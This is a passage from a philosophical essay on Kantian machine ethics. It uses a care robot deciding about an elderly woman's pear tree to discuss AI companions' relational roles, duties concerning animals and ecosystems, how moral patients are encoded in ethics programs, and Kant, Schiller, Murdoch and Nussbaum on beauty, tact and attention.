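- **transaction**, where people keep track of what they give and receive;
- **hierarchy**, where one has authority over the other;
- **mating**, which covers sexual and romantic partnership.

Reinecke and Earp report that a representative sample of Americans expected strong care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. Such patterns of expectations predicted other people's moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. For instance, people thought it worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in relationships where they expected more care.

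Earp and colleagues imagine a chatbot that tells a lonely, depressed user it can't discuss their personal life and suggests they look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a failure from a mental health app but might be appropriate from a maths tutor. A Kantian can include the chatbot's role in the circumstances of the maxim, but has to learn from somewhere else what people expect of a tutor.

AI systems may be unable to fill a caring role completely. Earp and colleagues assume that current systems aren't conscious and so have no welfare for a user to look after in return. The systems' help also depends on the choices of a company whose interest in the user may be commercial. When the company behind the companion app Replika stopped its companions from taking part in romance, some users said the change had harmed them. If designers keep reminding users of the company's role, users may feel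 that their companion doesn't care about them, but without the reminders they may confide things they would otherwise have kept private.

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that companion apps invite people to expect commitment, vulnerability and reconciliation without meeting the conditions that make those expectations reasonable. Reconciliation is a problem for care robots too. Sedlakova (2026) points out in *What ethical AI and robots could mean* that trusting a therapist partly means trusting that she is responsible for what she does and can justify it or apologise. If Ruth's robot arranged for the wrong tree to be cut down, it could say sorry, but a person would have to take responsibility and make amends.

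Expectations of AI are also still changing. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), people with AI partners wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity applied to them. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) found it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from chatbots after the study than before it. A robot that simply followed people's expectations would also help to change them by its presence.

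Even settled expectations can be unjust. Earp and colleagues say their model describes norms without endorsing them. If a society expects widowed mothers to defer to their sons, a robot that learned this norm would help keep Ruth quiet. Kant's requirement to respect her as an equal would count against following the norm.

Sedlakova recommends judging an AI system by whether it supports or hinders the human practices and relationships it enters, rather than by how closely it resembles a person. By that standard, what happens between Ruth and her son matters more than how attached she becomes to the robot.

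### Ruth's fear of being a burden

Ruth's agreement in version B is valid, but it may come from fear of being a burden. Perhaps she thinks her son will visit less often if she is difficult.

Gilligan describes a high school senior, Iris, who believed that if she said what she felt, nobody would want to be with her, "but you have to have relationships". Gilligan observes that silence doesn't solve the problem, because Iris is then not really present in the relationships she is trying to keep. Similarly, Ruth may be protecting her son's visits while losing what makes them worth having.

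A detector of sadness wouldn't reveal this, since Ruth would be sad about the tree whether she gave it up from fear or from love. The robot would need to represent more of the relationship:

- what she thinks her son will do if she refuses;
- what she relies on him for, and whether anyone else could provide it;
- whether she has ever refused him anything, and how they made up afterwards;
- what he believes about her wishes.

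With this information, the robot could consider whether she would still agree if she were sure her son would keep visiting. If she would, the tree is a present to him and the robot should not interfere. If she wouldn't, then even though she says the same words, she is agreeing because she is afraid he will stop visiting.

The robot can't be certain which it is, and respect limits what it may do to find out. It shouldn't keep questioning her until she changes her answer, or tell her son about her private worries. It could raise the subject when she is alone and make it easy for her to say no. It could also offer to arrange other transport to her appointments, so that she would risk less by refusing.

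Her son could do more than the robot, by promising to come every Sunday whatever she decides about the tree.

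## Animals, species and ecosystems

Even if Ruth and her son happily agreed about the pear tree, the birds would still lose their nest. A full Kantian agent has duties concerning the birds, but it owes those duties to human beings.

### What Kant forbids, and why

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that human beings have duties only to human beings, because a duty to someone is "moral constraint by that subject's will". An animal can't make moral laws, so it can't place us under a duty. In Kant's view, people who think they owe something to a dog have mistaken a duty *regarding* the dog for a duty *to* it.

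Someone who promises to water a neighbour's tomatoes has a duty regarding the tomatoes but owes it to the neighbour. Under the definition in Svoboda's *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, a person has an indirect duty regarding a thing if a duty they owe directly to someone requires something concerning that thing.

Kant thinks our duties regarding animals are duties to ourselves. He argues that cruelty dulls our shared feeling of animals' suffering, and so weakens a disposition that is "very serviceable to morality in one's relations with other people". He argues similarly against wantonly destroying beautiful plants and crystals, because it puts our love of beauty at risk.

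From this Kant derives rules that were demanding for their time. People may kill animals, but quickly and painlessly, and not for mere sport. They may make animals work, but not beyond their capacities. They must not perform agonising experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" when they could reach the same end without them. They should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service, as if it were a member of the household. Korsgaard (2004) adds in *Fellow Creatures* that Kant sometimes told his students how the philosopher Leibniz carefully returned a worm to its leaf after studying it.

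Kant's lectures, which survive as students' notes, give a slightly different reason for treating animals well from the one in his *Metaphysics of Morals*. In a passage that *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) quotes, he calls animals an "analogue of humanity". A dog's faithful service resembles human merit, so an owner who looks after the dog when it is old practises a duty to humanity. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) points out that Kant himself authorised only the section in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and emphasises that section's link to strict duties to oneself.

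Critics often object that Kant relies on a doubtful psychological claim, that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to people. Camenzind (2021) concludes in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* that this objection applies only to Kant's lectures. But Kant's published argument also seems to depend on a psychological claim, because if cruelty to animals didn't dull people's feelings, his stated reason for forbidding it would no longer apply.

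Camenzind also explains how Kant's rules on animal experiments differ from modern ones. Kant allows a painful experiment if it has an important purpose that nobody could achieve with less harm. A utilitarian would then ask whether the benefit outweighs the animals' suffering, as most European rules now require. Kant does not require this comparison, because in his theory the animals' interests have no weight of their own.

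### The wrong reason

Many critics accept Kant's prohibitions on cruelty to animals but object to his reason for them. Schopenhauer complained that Kant wants us to feel sympathy for animals "only for practice". Svoboda discusses a man who has trained himself to distinguish sharply between humans and animals and to regard harm to animals as morally irrelevant. The man tortures kittens for amusement but remains perfectly decent to people. If cruelty to animals matters only because it leads to cruelty to people, he has no moral reason to stop.

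Svoboda defends a stronger kind of indirect duty. Each of us has a duty to ourselves to become more virtuous, and someone who knowingly causes an organism unnecessary harm weakens a virtue or develops a vice. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial or if a reasonable, less harmful means would achieve it. A man who tortures kittens therefore violates a duty to himself, even if he treats people well. Svoboda says this principle would arguably require many of us to give up meat.

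Sparing a kitten for the sake of one's own character may still seem self-absorbed. Svoboda replies that nobody can become benevolent without sincere concern for others, just as nobody can become a good friend while ignoring the friend's needs. That is true, but it doesn't explain why indifference to kittens is a vice when indifference to footballs isn't. The obvious explanation is that kittens suffer and that their suffering matters, which Kant's theory leaves out.

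Kant's argument also works less well for a machine than for a person. Cruelty can't dull a robot's sympathy if the robot has none. It should still avoid wringing a pigeon's neck in front of a child, who might become more callous. But if nobody is watching, even a robot that follows all of Kant's ethics may have no reason to spare the pigeon. Svoboda's version might help if a machine can have virtues, or if it learns from its own behaviour and could become rougher with people. Otherwise the robot's builders would have to give it a rule against cruelty that doesn't depend on Kant's argument.

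### Respect for fragments of reason

In *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature*, Allen Wood and O'Neill each ask how much of Kant's position a Kantian must keep. Wood defends Kant's basic theory and most of his conclusions about animals, but criticises how Kant argues for them.

Svoboda (2023) reports in *A Kantian Approach to the Moral Considerability of Non-human Nature* that Wood calls Kant's ethics "logocentric", or centred on reason, because every value in it depends on the dignity of rational nature. Wood distinguishes this from the "personification principle", the further assumption that rational nature has a claim on us only "in the person of a being who actually possesses it". He thinks the exclusion of animals comes from this principle.

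A Kantian who drops the personification principle can argue that rational nature deserves respect, and that we can show respect or contempt for it even where it is incomplete. A small child can't yet reason well, but someone who treats the child as a thing shows contempt for reason. Many animals also have parts of rational nature, such as desires and some ability to pursue what they want. On this view, respect for rational nature therefore includes respect for these parts of it.

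The main difficulty is that a part needn't share the value of the whole, just as a peg from a precious violin may be worth very little. Wood needs to show that desire without reason still deserves respect, which is close to what his critics deny. The argument also seems to give an odd reason for helping a dog with a broken leg. The dog needs help because it is in pain, whether or not its mind resembles part of ours. If the ability to plan is one of the fragments, a chess program may also have more of it than a hen.

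### Who has duties and who benefits from them

Onora O'Neill (1997), in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, says that all ethics is human-centred in the limited sense that its arguments are addressed to agents, since only they can follow moral reasoning and act on it. But this leaves open whom agents should protect. A law can forbid drivers to run over hedgehogs even though hedgehogs can't understand it.

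O'Neill starts with obligations instead of rights or values. Someone who starts with rights must first identify who or what holds them, and it is hard to show that a marsh can hold rights, but an obligation needs only an agent who can carry it out. If we have good reason to reject a principle of needless destruction, we should reject it for people, animals and marshes alike.

Utilitarians, like Kantians, find parts of nature difficult. Tonetto (2022) reports O'Neill's point that utilitarians can take account of animals' pleasure and pain, but their subjective idea of value makes it hard for them to value things that have no experiences.

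Kant argued that we can't owe animals anything because they can't obligate us. Separating agents from beneficiaries answers this argument by showing that animals could benefit from our obligations, but someone still has to argue for each obligation. O'Neill calls the resulting reasons for protecting nature "quite strong if incomplete", and accepts that they won't support everything opponents of speciesism want. Camenzind notes that O'Neill elsewhere calls claims on behalf of non-rational beings "easy to state" but "hard to establish".

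### Creatures that matter to themselves

Korsgaard tries to supply the missing argument but sees little hope of getting it from the universal law test. Hunting, eating and experimenting on animals would still work if everyone did them, so the test doesn't rule them out. Even tricks that rely on an animal's trust may pass, such as a researcher calling "Here kitty kitty kitty" to lure a former pet onto the laboratory table. If everyone did this, cats would probably still be fooled, whereas lenders would learn to distrust false promises. Korsgaard considers this a fault in the test, since it would also fail to protect gullible people.

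Her own argument starts from Kant's reasons for the humanity test:

1. The things we pursue, such as food, warmth and company, aren't valuable in themselves. We value them because they suit our needs and interests.
2. A rational being asks whether its ends are worth pursuing. When we decide that they are, we treat our own needs as important, and so treat ourselves as ends.
3. We also claim that other people should respect these ends, which makes our importance a law for everyone.
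4. Much of what we value in this way is good for us as animals. We object to torture because it hurts, as well as because it overrides our choices.
5. By making this claim, we commit ourselves to the principle that the good of any creature that matters to itself deserves respect.
6. Other animals experience and pursue their own good, so they matter to themselves, and the principle covers them.

Korsgaard thinks Kant missed this conclusion because he confused two meanings of "end in itself". It can mean a being whose good gives everyone a reason, or a being that can make laws. She draws an analogy with a country where only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. A woman there had no part in making the law, but she can still demand that a man obey it. Similarly, the moral laws we make can protect animals even though animals have no part in making them.

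A member of Korsgaard's audience objected that we might value animal nature only in rational beings. She replied with a case that Allan Gibbard had suggested to her, in which you are about to lose your reason for good and can decide now whether anyone will torture you afterwards. You could hardly say that the torture wouldn't matter.

The reply shows that we value freedom from pain even for times when we can no longer reason. It is less clear that this justifies concern for other animals, since you may care about the torture because the victim will be *you*. Korsgaard answers that "because it is mine" gives nobody else a reason to respect your good. So when we make claims on one another, we need a reason that others can share, and a good candidate is that pain is bad for the one who feels it. A critic could still say that the shared reason is membership of a community of rational beings,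 including those who have lost the ability to reason.

Other Kantians think it is a mistake to try to include direct duties to animals. *Kant on our duties regarding animals* argues that any such attempt violates basic principles of Kant's moral theory. That may well be right about Kant, but for someone designing a machine, it mainly affects whether to call the result purely Kantian.

The practical results are severe. Korsgaard thinks citizens of developed countries don't need to hunt or eat animals, and that the benefits to humans don't by themselves justify cruel experiments. She also admits that nobody could treat every animal as an end, because living things prey on one another. She takes this to mean that the world falls short of our standards, not that the standards are wrong. A person might accept that conclusion, but it would be a problem for a program like Singh's, which requires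 obligations never to contradict each other.

### From animals to plants and mountains

In a footnote, Korsgaard says that "at the risk of being thought a complete lunatic" she is tempted to go further. She observes that a drooping plant seems to give us a reason to water it, and that we wince when someone breaks a well-made tool. She suggests that perhaps we should treat everything according to what is good or bad for it.

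Svoboda argues for this suggestion by starting with our natural good, which is whatever enables us to function well as the kind of thing we are. We value this good, and some of it, such as survival and reproduction, belongs to us simply as living things. If we think our survival deserves respect because it is a living thing's good, we can't consistently deny the same respect to a pear tree's survival. Svoboda even suggests that mountains might have a good, since physical integrity is part of a human being's good, and miners who remove a mountaintop destroy the mountain's physical integrity.

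The weak step is the claim that we value survival simply as living things. Many people wouldn't want their bodies kept alive for decades after they had permanently lost consciousness. This suggests that they value survival mainly for the experiences and activities it makes possible, which a pear tree doesn't have.

If plants have claims on us, we violate some of them whenever we eat. Svoboda proposes treating many of our duties to non-human nature as wide duties, while the duty to keep oneself alive is strict, so a person may eat a carrot without doing wrong. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the new duties easier to set aside, which was one of the complaints against Kant's indirect duties.

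### Protecting a species

Even on Svoboda's view, the individual bird or tree is what matters. He leaves open whether species and ecosystems have a natural good. A species can't feel anything and has no will to override.

The American ecologist Aldo Leopold took the opposite approach in "The Land Ethic", part of *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He called an action right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, which includes soils, waters, plants and animals. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed this into a theory that the good of the community determines how we should treat its members. In a 1980 essay, he argued that shooting deer might sometimes be a moral requirement, because too many deer would damage the rest of the community.

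Korsgaard, who says we certainly don't need to hunt, would find it hard to accept killing deer for the good of a forest, because the deer matters to itself and the forest doesn't. Humans do far more damage to ecosystems than deer, which raises the alarming question of whether people could be sacrificed too. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan called views that sacrifice individuals to the biotic whole "environmental fascism". Callicott later gave many of our duties to other people priority over duties to ecosystems. A Kantian doesn't need that revision, because the humanity test already forbids sacrificing a person for the good of a forest.

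Kantians can instead protect nature for the sake of present and future people. Varden (2022), in *Kant and the Environment*, argues that a state must maintain a just legal order over time, and may therefore pass environmental laws to keep the country habitable for later generations. If its citizens inherit toxic waste from a time when people knew less, they must find a public way to pay for cleaning it up. This argument supports strong action on climate, water and soil, but it gives much less protection to a rare beetle that nobody would miss and no human activity depends on.

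Varden also starts from human needs. We are embodied creatures who characteristically need access to nature, as well as healthy food, to stay well. She describes how climbing a mountain can make someone feel at home in the world and more able to do what is right. A Kantian state therefore has reason to provide parks and protect landscapes. But a park with three common kinds of bird might meet this need as well as a marsh with forty. Varden wants us to value rivers and forests more richly than this, but she says she doesn't yet have an account of what kind of beings they are.

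The remaining Kantian argument for protecting species and ecosystems appeals to virtue. Svoboda's rule against unnecessary harm would forbid draining a marsh for amusement. But he acknowledges that passing up a chance to help preserve wetlands isn't necessarily wrong, because there are other ways to become virtuous. His rule also concerns harm to individual organisms. A species of frog may disappear if a hundred farmers each drain one wet field for a good reason, even though none of them need be guilty of a vice.

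Applying the universal law test means considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Korsgaard notes that the test might rule out hunting or fishing a species to extinction, because if everyone overfished, nobody would have any fish to catch. But she says the duty would still be to other people who might want to fish.

### Who is on the list

In a program, the dispute over animals becomes a question of which beings to list as moral patients. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) define a moral patient in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* as an entity that matters morally for its own sake. They think that with animals, it is often far worse to leave out a being that matters than to include one that doesn't. Their example is farming, animal research and similar industries, which kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates every year.

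*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* describes ethical theories in a format that includes a field for the kinds of moral patient each theory recognises. The possible entries are "human", "otherAnimal", "nature" and "otherSentient", but the Kantian template contains only "human". A user who sets up a robot with this template can choose whom it acts for and how much weight it gives to a drunk person's requests, but can't add animals.

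The template protects animals less than Kant did. A maxim of kicking a dog to relieve one's anger would probably pass both of the template's principles, because kicking would still relieve anger if everyone did it and the dog doesn't count as a moral patient. Kant would have condemned the kick under his indirect duties regarding animals, which the template omits.

The same system's utilitarian template also recognises only humans, although Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. Of the system's four theories, only Christian divine command theory, which bases right and wrong on God's commands, includes animals and nature. If Ruth wanted her robot to take the birds into account, she would have to switch it from Kant's ethics to the Ten Commandments. The commandments don't allow exceptions, so the ban on killing, taken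 literally, would also cover plants, including the pear tree and the lettuces in her vegetable patch.

### Adding the birds

Lindner and Bentzen's humanity program is easier to change, because a programmer writes the list for each situation. In version B, where Ruth has reluctantly agreed to the felling, the programmer can add the birds as a patient, together with one new equation and one new row:

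nestLost := treeGone

(nestLost, birds, −)

The narrow reading protects only patients whom the robot uses to reach its goal, while the broad reading protects everyone the robot affects. The verdicts on felling the tree are as follows:

| Harms in the table | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's grief only | Permits | Forbids |
| Ruth's grief and the lost nest | Permits | Forbids |
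| The lost nest only, because Ruth is glad to see the tree go | Permits | Forbids |
| Neither | Permits | Permits |

On the narrow reading, the birds make no difference because the robot isn't using them. The kitchen would be just as light if the tree had no nest in it. This reading is correct to a point, since most of the harm people do to wild animals is a side effect. Clearing a forest for farmland, for example, kills animals that nobody wanted to use.

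On the broad reading, the birds' loss is enough to forbid felling the tree even if Ruth is happy to lose it. But every minus counts the same, so a disturbed worm would matter as much as a nest full of chicks. If worms are on the list, the robot couldn't dig a flower bed unless one of its goals was to benefit them.

Lindner and Bentzen's further principle requires the agent to choose the permitted action whose goals benefit the most patients. This causes another problem, because the verdict can depend on how the programmer counts the animals. Suppose the narrow reading permits felling the tree, which benefits one patient, the son, and the robot could instead leave the tree alone to protect the nest. If the programmer has entered "birds" as a single patient, the numbers are equal and the robot may do either. If the programmer has entered two parents and four chicks separately, the robot must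 leave the tree standing.

Numbers for how much each patient gains or loses would help here too. A sensible person would also suggest waiting until the chicks have flown, which would spare them and still give the son his light. The robot can consider this option only if the programmer has included it among the available actions.

### Adding the garden

The garden's ecology is much harder to add. The programmer can type "garden" into the list of patients, but must then decide whether losing the tree is good or bad for it. Without the tree, the garden would have fewer nesting places and fewer insects that live on old bark, but more sun and perhaps more wild flowers and bees. The robot can ask Ruth which outcome she prefers, but nobody can ask the garden. An ecologist could describe both outcomes accurately without finding a fact about which one the garden needs.

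The programmer also has to decide where the garden ends as a moral patient. The birds feed in the hedge next door, and the tree's roots may share fungi with other plants in the street. If the list of patients includes the garden, the birds and the tree, the program may count the same loss three times.

The program's test for causation is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a hundred families in the district each want to fell an old fruit tree, and the local woodpeckers will die out if more than fifty do. To find out whether Ruth's robot causes this, the program sets "fell" to false and checks whether the woodpeckers survive. They don't, because the other ninety-nine trees still come down. The program therefore doesn't count any single felling as a cause. Even if the programmer adds the woodpeckers as a patient and marks their disappearance as very bad, no robot in the district has to consider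 it.

The universal law test requires the robot to imagine everyone felling their trees. The woodpeckers would be gone in that world, but the maxim passes because the kitchens would be lighter, which is all the sons wanted.

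## Beauty, tone and other aesthetic features

Ruth's pear tree would be beautiful even if no bird had ever nested in it, and that might be a reason to keep it. If the tree has to go, somebody must tell Ruth when, and could do it gently or in a way that makes a sad week worse. The charge that a Kantian machine is blind to beauty covers both the tree's beauty and the tone of the news, but an agent can be sensitive to either without being sensitive to the other. A gardener who loves trees, for example, may still be tactless.

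### Destroying beautiful things

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant condemns a "propensity to wanton destruction" of beautiful plants and crystals as a breach of duty to oneself, because it weakens a person's ability to love such things without any thought of using them. Kant says this love isn't itself moral but prepares people for morality, presumably because they also need to value one another apart from any use.

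The rule is narrow because it condemns only a propensity to wanton destruction. Felling one tree hardly breaks it, and Ruth's son wants to let light into the house, so his act isn't wanton. In *Duties Regarding Nature*, Svoboda defends a broader reading that covers any treatment of plants that makes a person morally worse. On that reading, the son should at least ask whether pruning would be enough.

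Neither reading gives the care robot a reason to spare the tree. As far as anyone knows, the robot has no love of beauty to weaken. The son does, but his duty to preserve it is a duty to himself, and Kant denies that anyone has a duty to make another person perfect. A robot that followed all of Kant's ethics could therefore conclude that felling the tree was bad for the son's character and still book the tree surgeon.

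### Pleasure without wanting

Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) explains this kind of love by comparing three ways of liking something. We can find Canary wine pleasant without minding that others dislike it. To call something good, we must know what sort of thing it ought to be. To find a flower beautiful, we need neither an appetite for it nor a concept of what it is for. Kant calls this pleasure disinterested because it doesn't depend on what the flower's existence does for us. Since nothing peculiar to us explains the pleasure, we expect everyone to share it, and Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to call a house "beautiful for me".

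Some of this helps Ruth. If her son says the tree is just a matter of taste, he is treating it like the wine, and on Kant's account he ought to go outside and look at it. But no argument could force him to find it beautiful. Kant says there can be no rule for this, and that we want to see the coat, house or flower with our own eyes.

A remark in the same discussion supports the critics of Kantian machines. Kant says that the good concerns every rational being, while beauty concerns only those that are also animals. He gives spirits as an example of rational beings that are not animals, and a machine built to be purely rational seems to be in the same position. It could know its duty without finding anything beautiful, and Kant would see no moral defect in that.

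A machine could still predict what people find beautiful. Kant distinguishes "This rose is beautiful", which a person can judge only by looking, from "Roses in general are beautiful", which generalises from many such judgements. A program trained on people's ratings of gardens could make similar generalisations. It could predict that a mature pear tree in flower would please most people who see it, and Ruth could tell it what the tree means to her.

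### The lover of wild flowers

Kant believes that taking an immediate interest in natural beauty is "always a mark of a good soul". He imagines someone who watches a wild flower or an insect alone, without intending to tell anyone about it, and who would be sorry if it disappeared from nature, even if it did him some harm. Kant doesn't think that good taste makes people good, though, and he admits that experts in taste are often vain and capricious.

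Suppose we trick this man by planting artificial flowers and putting carved birds in the trees. They look just like real ones, but his interest vanishes when he finds out. Kant also describes a jovial host who hid a boy in a thicket to imitate a nightingale's song with a reed. The guests were delighted, but Kant says nobody would keep listening after discovering the trick.

His explanation is that morality gives us ends to achieve in a natural world that might have been unsuited to them. When a flower that nobody designed for our enjoyment pleases us, that is a sign that nature and our minds fit together. According to Kant, only people who already care about morality take an interest in that sign, so their interest in the flower is evidence about their character. If Ruth's son loved old trees, that might suggest he was a good man, but it wouldn't prove that he should keep this one.

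Kant also calls beauty a symbol of the morally good. His example of a symbol is a hand-mill that stands for a despotic state. The two look nothing alike, but we think about them in a similar way, as machines driven by a single will. Beauty can symbolise the good because we also judge these two in similar ways. In both cases we approve of something directly, without a selfish interest, and expect everyone to agree, although moral judgement uses concepts and taste does not. Kant thinks this resemblance is why we call trees majestic and colours innocent. He also thinks taste can lead people gradually from the pleasures of the senses to a habit of moral interest.

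The symbolism gives no reason to protect any particular tree. *Kant on beauty as the symbol of morality* concludes that any beautiful object can serve as the symbol, so if Ruth lost her pear tree, the magnolia next door would do just as well. The paper also concludes that the symbolism is no argument for morality.

### Does beauty count for its own sake?

In Kant's theory, the tree's beauty depends on how its form suits human minds, so it isn't a property that the tree has by itself. The British philosopher G. E. Moore held a different view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked his readers to imagine one world as beautiful as possible and another that was a heap of filth, and to suppose that nobody could ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one.

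A Kantian can object that Moore's readers have to picture both worlds to compare them, so they can't really leave out the observer. That seems a fair objection to the thought experiment, but it doesn't prove Moore wrong.

Most decisions about beauty don't depend on whether beauty matters when nobody sees it, because somebody usually does. English councils, for example, can forbid owners to fell a tree "in the interests of amenity", which in practice depends a lot on whether the public can see and enjoy it. A full Kantian agent can accept that kind of reason, since it has a duty to promote other people's happiness. But it would then be protecting the tree for the sake of the people who enjoy it, not for its beauty. That reason may be enough to protect a tree in a suburban garden, but it gives no protection to a valley that nobody visits.

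### Schiller on doing one's duty gladly

In a famous epigram by the German poet Friedrich Schiller, a man confesses that he likes serving his friends and fears that he therefore isn't virtuous. He is advised to learn to despise them and then do his duty with aversion. Beiser's *Schiller vs Kant* discusses the influential reading on which Schiller attributes to Kant the view that an action has moral worth only if the agent doesn't want to do it.

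Schiller makes his serious criticism in the 1793 essay *On Grace and Dignity*, which begins with the Greek story that the goddess of beauty owned a girdle that made its wearer charming. She could lend it to someone who wasn't beautiful, so grace can't be the same as good looks. Schiller finds grace in the way people move and speak when their duty and their inclinations agree. A person with what he calls a beautiful soul can do even difficult duties as easily as if by instinct.

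Schiller complains that Kant presents duty with a harshness that frightens away the Graces, the goddesses of charm. He argues that morality asks us to be good people as well as to perform good acts, and that someone who has to suppress his feelings every time he does right isn't yet fully good. He says Kant cared only for the servants of the house and forgot its children, who do gladly what the servants do under orders. Schiller still doesn't want inclination to decide what our duty is.

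People whose feelings and duty conflict can still show dignity. In *On Dignity*, the part of his essay about such conflicts, Schiller calls complete harmony an ideal people must strive for. *Schiller and Kant on Grace and Beauty* argues that he meant harmony as an aesthetic requirement and agreed with Kant that dignity must win when the two conflict. Sommer (2016), in *Beauty, Grace and Morality in Schiller's 'On Grace and Dignity'*, likewise denies that Schiller was trying to refute the foundation of Kant's ethics.

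Kant answered Schiller's essay in a footnote to the second edition of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*. He calls the essay masterly and says that he and Schiller agree on the most important principles. But he says he can't combine duty with grace, because duty is unconditional and inspires awe. The Graces may accompany virtue, but "when duty alone is the theme, they keep a respectful distance". He points out that Hercules became leader of the Muses only after defeating monsters. Kant allows that a cheerful heart is a sign of real virtue, and suspects that people who do their duty in dejection secretly hate the moral law.

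*Kant and Schiller on Duty and Inclination* finds that both men played down a real disagreement over whether a theory of ethics could connect duty with inclination, which Schiller thought possible and Kant did not. The disagreement matters less for how an agent should speak to Ruth, because Kant also makes good manners a duty. In a short passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he recommends courtesy, hospitality and gentleness, and calls it a duty of virtue "to associate the graces with virtue". He compares these manners to small change and thinks they deceive nobody, because everyone knows how little they are worth.

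A full Kantian robot therefore ought to be courteous, although the duty does little to help it decide what to say. It also shouldn't treat every detail as a moral question, because a robot that examined its conscience before each greeting would be exhausting to live with. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant calls a man "fantastically virtuous" if he can't regard even the choice between beer and wine as morally indifferent.

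Schiller would be harder to satisfy. He thought real grace came unforced from a person's character, and he disliked grace learned by imitation, which he associated with the theatre and dancing masters. A robot's pleasant manner is probably imitation, but nurses also practise their bedside manner, and patients benefit from it long before it comes naturally.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Tact requires an agent to see the other person accurately. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch imagines a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but common, noisy and childish. M hides this opinion and behaves beautifully to her. But she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, so she decides to look again. Gradually, D comes to seem to her spontaneous, high-spirited and youthful.

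Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so M's new opinion can't affect how M treats her. Murdoch thinks M has still done something morally important, which she calls attention. Following the French philosopher Simone Weil, she describes it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

M's treatment of D never changes, so the universal law test can't register her progress as a change in how she treats D. A full Kantian might quote Kant's advice to draw a veil over other people's faults and keep our judgements of them to ourselves. M was already doing that, but she still needed to find out whether D's faults really were faults. The answer depended on words like "vulgar" and "simple", which describe D's style as much as her morals.

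Murdoch thinks that beauty helps people pay attention. She describes looking out of a window, resentful and brooding on some injury to her prestige, when she sees a hovering kestrel. For a moment she thinks only of the kestrel, and afterwards the injury seems less important. A robot presumably has no prestige to brood on, which might make it a fairer observer than M. But it could have learned M's snobbery from the writing of people like her, and seeing something beautiful wouldn't correct that.

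### Nussbaum's father and daughter

In her essay *Finely Aware and Richly Responsible* (1985), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes an example from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie Verver and her father, Adam, are so close that both their marriages have suffered. Adam sees that he must let her go, and offers to move to America with his wife, Charlotte. As they talk, he pictures Maggie as a creature floating and shining in a warm summer sea.

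Nussbaum thinks that saying only that a father made a sacrifice for his daughter leaves out much of what he achieved. The picture of Maggie in the sea is part of how he comes to recognise her as a grown woman with her own desires, rather than as his little girl. If he had gone to America thinking she was ungrateful, he would have made the same sacrifice, but less well.

Nussbaum thinks people need general commitments, including rules, as well as fine perception, and that each should correct the other. A Kantian can agree with much of this, since a maxim may mention Maggie's happiness and independence. But it would be hard to put into a maxim how Adam should look at her while he talks.

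### When charm misleads

Adam and Maggie show wonderful tact in never mentioning the affair between Charlotte and Maggie's husband that lies behind their conversation. But they are arranging Charlotte's life without asking her, and Maggie later imagines Adam leading Charlotte by a silk halter round her neck. The scene between father and daughter is so lovely that a reader can easily forget Charlotte. In another essay on the novel, Nussbaum acknowledges how badly Maggie's love for her husband makes her treat Charlotte.

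M makes the opposite mistake at first, when D's awkward manners keep her from seeing D's good qualities. Such mistakes could be serious in a care home, where a resident who thanks everyone charmingly may get more attention than one who shouts and throws his tea, even if the second is in worse pain. A robot trained on how people respond to such residents could learn the same preference.

The humanity test offers real protection here, because the man who throws his tea has the same dignity as his neighbour. How gracefully Ruth's son asks the robot to deceive her also doesn't affect the test's result. Kant observes that there can be manners without virtue and politeness without goodwill.

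A defender of Murdoch or Nussbaum could say that these are failures of attention, and that the remedy is to look more carefully. Looking more carefully did correct M's view of D, but M looked again only because she suspected she was being unfair. A principle of equal respect can raise that suspicion in someone who is enjoying a charming person's company. Kant also advises people to think from everyone else's standpoint, and M might have learned something by considering what her son saw in D.

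### Finding the right description

A robot would need a report on Ruth's feelings, which often has to start from a remark that is hard to classify. Suppose she hears that the tree surgeon is coming and says, "Well, it never gave us many pears." She may be stating a fact, ending the conversation or trying to make the loss seem smaller.

Interpreting her remark takes reflective judgement, which is the search for a concept to fit a case. Vaccarino Bremner used it to explain how people improve their maxims, while Kant himself discusses it mainly in connection with beauty and the study of nature. A robot that already has its rule, such as to speak quietly after ten at night, can follow it without reflective judgement, using only a clock and a volume control.

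Reflective judgement does have a principle, which is that nature's many particular laws form a system we can understand. Scientists have to assume this when they study nature. Kant mentions the old sayings that nature takes the shortest way and makes no leaps. He adds that nobody can prove the assumption, and that when we find such order, we are as pleased as if we had been lucky. The principle encourages scientists to keep looking, but they can't use it to predict which laws they will find.

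Beauty is even harder to reduce to a procedure, because the search doesn't end in a concept. When we look at a beautiful flower, imagination and understanding are in what Kant calls "free play", and we recognise their harmony by a feeling of pleasure. Singh could program the universal law test because it has a definite input and a definite condition for failure. To program reflective judgement, someone would have to specify what makes a description fit before anyone had thought of the description.

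Some programs sort cases without a list of categories. A clustering program can divide photographs of gardens into groups that nobody has named, but its programmer has usually chosen how to measure how similar two photographs are. Language models come closer, since they can suggest several interpretations of Ruth's remark, including some that no programmer anticipated. Checking which interpretation is right is harder than checking an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, because Ruth may be too polite to say that the robot has misunderstood her.

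### Responsibility for a gesture

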